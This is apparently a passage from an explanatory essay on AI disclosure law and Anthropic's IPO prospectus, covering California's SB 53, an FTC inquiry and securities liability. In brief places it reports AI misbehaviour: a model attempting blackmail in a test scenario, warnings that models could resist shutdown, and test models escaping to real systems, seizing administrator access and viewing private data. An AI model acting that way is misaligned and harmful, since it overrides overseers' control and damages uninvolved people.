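SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report on how to put such laws into practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which California's act does not. An audit could establish which safeguards a company had actually put in place, which the Midas Project could not determine from public documents.

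Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers send the EU's AI Office fuller reports than they release to the public. Officials can examine details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish, but journalists can't check whether a system card fairly summarizes what the officials received.

The Carnegie report views SB 53 favourably. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or be too late if they wait, so it makes sense to start with a law that produces evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. So far the act is stronger on disclosure than on verification. It requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit or give the Office of Emergency Services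 power to test models.

The report calls the act a "critical first step" and acknowledges that California needs stronger arrangements for testing and enough information about serious incidents. Johnston's complaint about the low floor is harsher but partly consistent with the report, since both imply that the present rules aren't enough. The report also discloses that one author now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These contributors have relevant expertise, but some now have an interest in how the state applies the law.

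Congress could change all of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. The Carnegie report described the federal government as still grappling with similar questions in November 2026. Outsiders would lose little if a federal law replaced SB 53 with equal or stronger duties, but if it overrode the state rules without replacing them, publication would become largely voluntary again in California.

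### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already enforces a broader federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies even when there is no risk of mass death. In principle, it could cover a false claim in a system card about privacy or how well a safeguard works, if the claim was likely to mislead customers about something important to them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

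An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In October, the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

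The inquiry was open when Anthropic disclosed it in late October. A demand for information is not an accusation, and the list of subjects is too broad to tell whether the FTC is interested in any statement from a system card. But the FTC can obtain internal records that would let it compare what a company knew with what it published.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic disclosed the FTC's demand in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

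Investors can sue over a prospectus if it contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact that the company had to include. Good faith is hardly any defence for the company, which makes this rule stricter than SB 53's. A separate rule against fraud in connection with buying or selling shares can cover statements outside the prospectus, potentially including a system card, but investors have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

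Damages for a false statement in a prospectus can far exceed California's penalties. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement in the prospectus caused the price to fall to $82, and every share sold supported a valid claim, losses would total about $980 million. But investors can recover under the prospectus rule only if the shares are worth less than the offer price, and Anthropic's opened at $111.50. A lie that endangered the public but never lowered the share price might therefore give shareholders nothing to claim.

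Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages. Long lists are common because a company that has warned investors of a risk is better protected if that risk materialises, so the number of pages is a poor measure of candour here too.

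The prospectus and the cards cover some of the same dangers, but with different kinds of detail.

| Subject | In Anthropic's system cards | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe to release | Opus 5.5 has no CB-2 capabilities, the level that concerns new weapons | Release decisions involve judgement, and safeguards may prove inadequate |
| Blackmail | Opus 4 attempted it in 84% of runs of one contrived scenario | Models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep operating |
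| AI research | Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, against an estimated 85% for a model able to replace research staff | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate new models |
| Late discoveries | A 24-hour check missed the most concerning behaviour of early Mythos versions | New abilities may come to light only after release |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the passage on release decisions, in which Anthropic also says it can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. This is consistent with the Opus 5.5 card, since a company can reach a conclusion and admit that it might be wrong. But the warning is more useful to the card's readers than to investors, because the card's readers are deciding whether to trust the rating. Someone can dispute the card's rates and thresholds, while a statement that models "could" do something is almost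 impossible to prove false.

The warning about late discoveries quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* also mentions the expense of withdrawing or retraining a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when Anthropic uses its own models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and would be hard to detect.

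### New facts in the prospectus

The prospectus reported some events as well as giving warnings. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new base model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report this delay publicly, because the company hadn't released the model.

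Anthropic also reported that four models had reached real computer systems from test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

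NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report, calls these failures "previously undisclosed". That is doubtful because Anthropic had announced similar breaches in July and September. The prospectus may have added detail to known incidents rather than revealed new ones. Companies have a legal reason to include such detail, since American courts have found that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

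A prospectus can also show what pressure a company is under to release models. Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that depends this heavily on new models loses money quickly if it postpones one, which is useful for readers to know when the company judges a model safe enough to release in a system card.

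In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus using his usual method for system cards and found that Anthropic played down the danger considerably. He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He also took the document to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic later told Axios that it might hold back, which is compatible with his reading if the company meant delaying a particular model but not falling behind indefinitely. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported such a delay on 1 December, of at least six weeks, to make sure a model met safety standards.

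Investors are a limited substitute for the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of what could go wrong for everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Shareholders also have little control over Anthropic. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but The Tech Portal notes that they can't outvote the founders or the trust.

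OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so outsiders have no comparable prospectus for the developer with the most incidents on the public record. The rule against fraud already covers its private share sales, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish the information it gives those investors.
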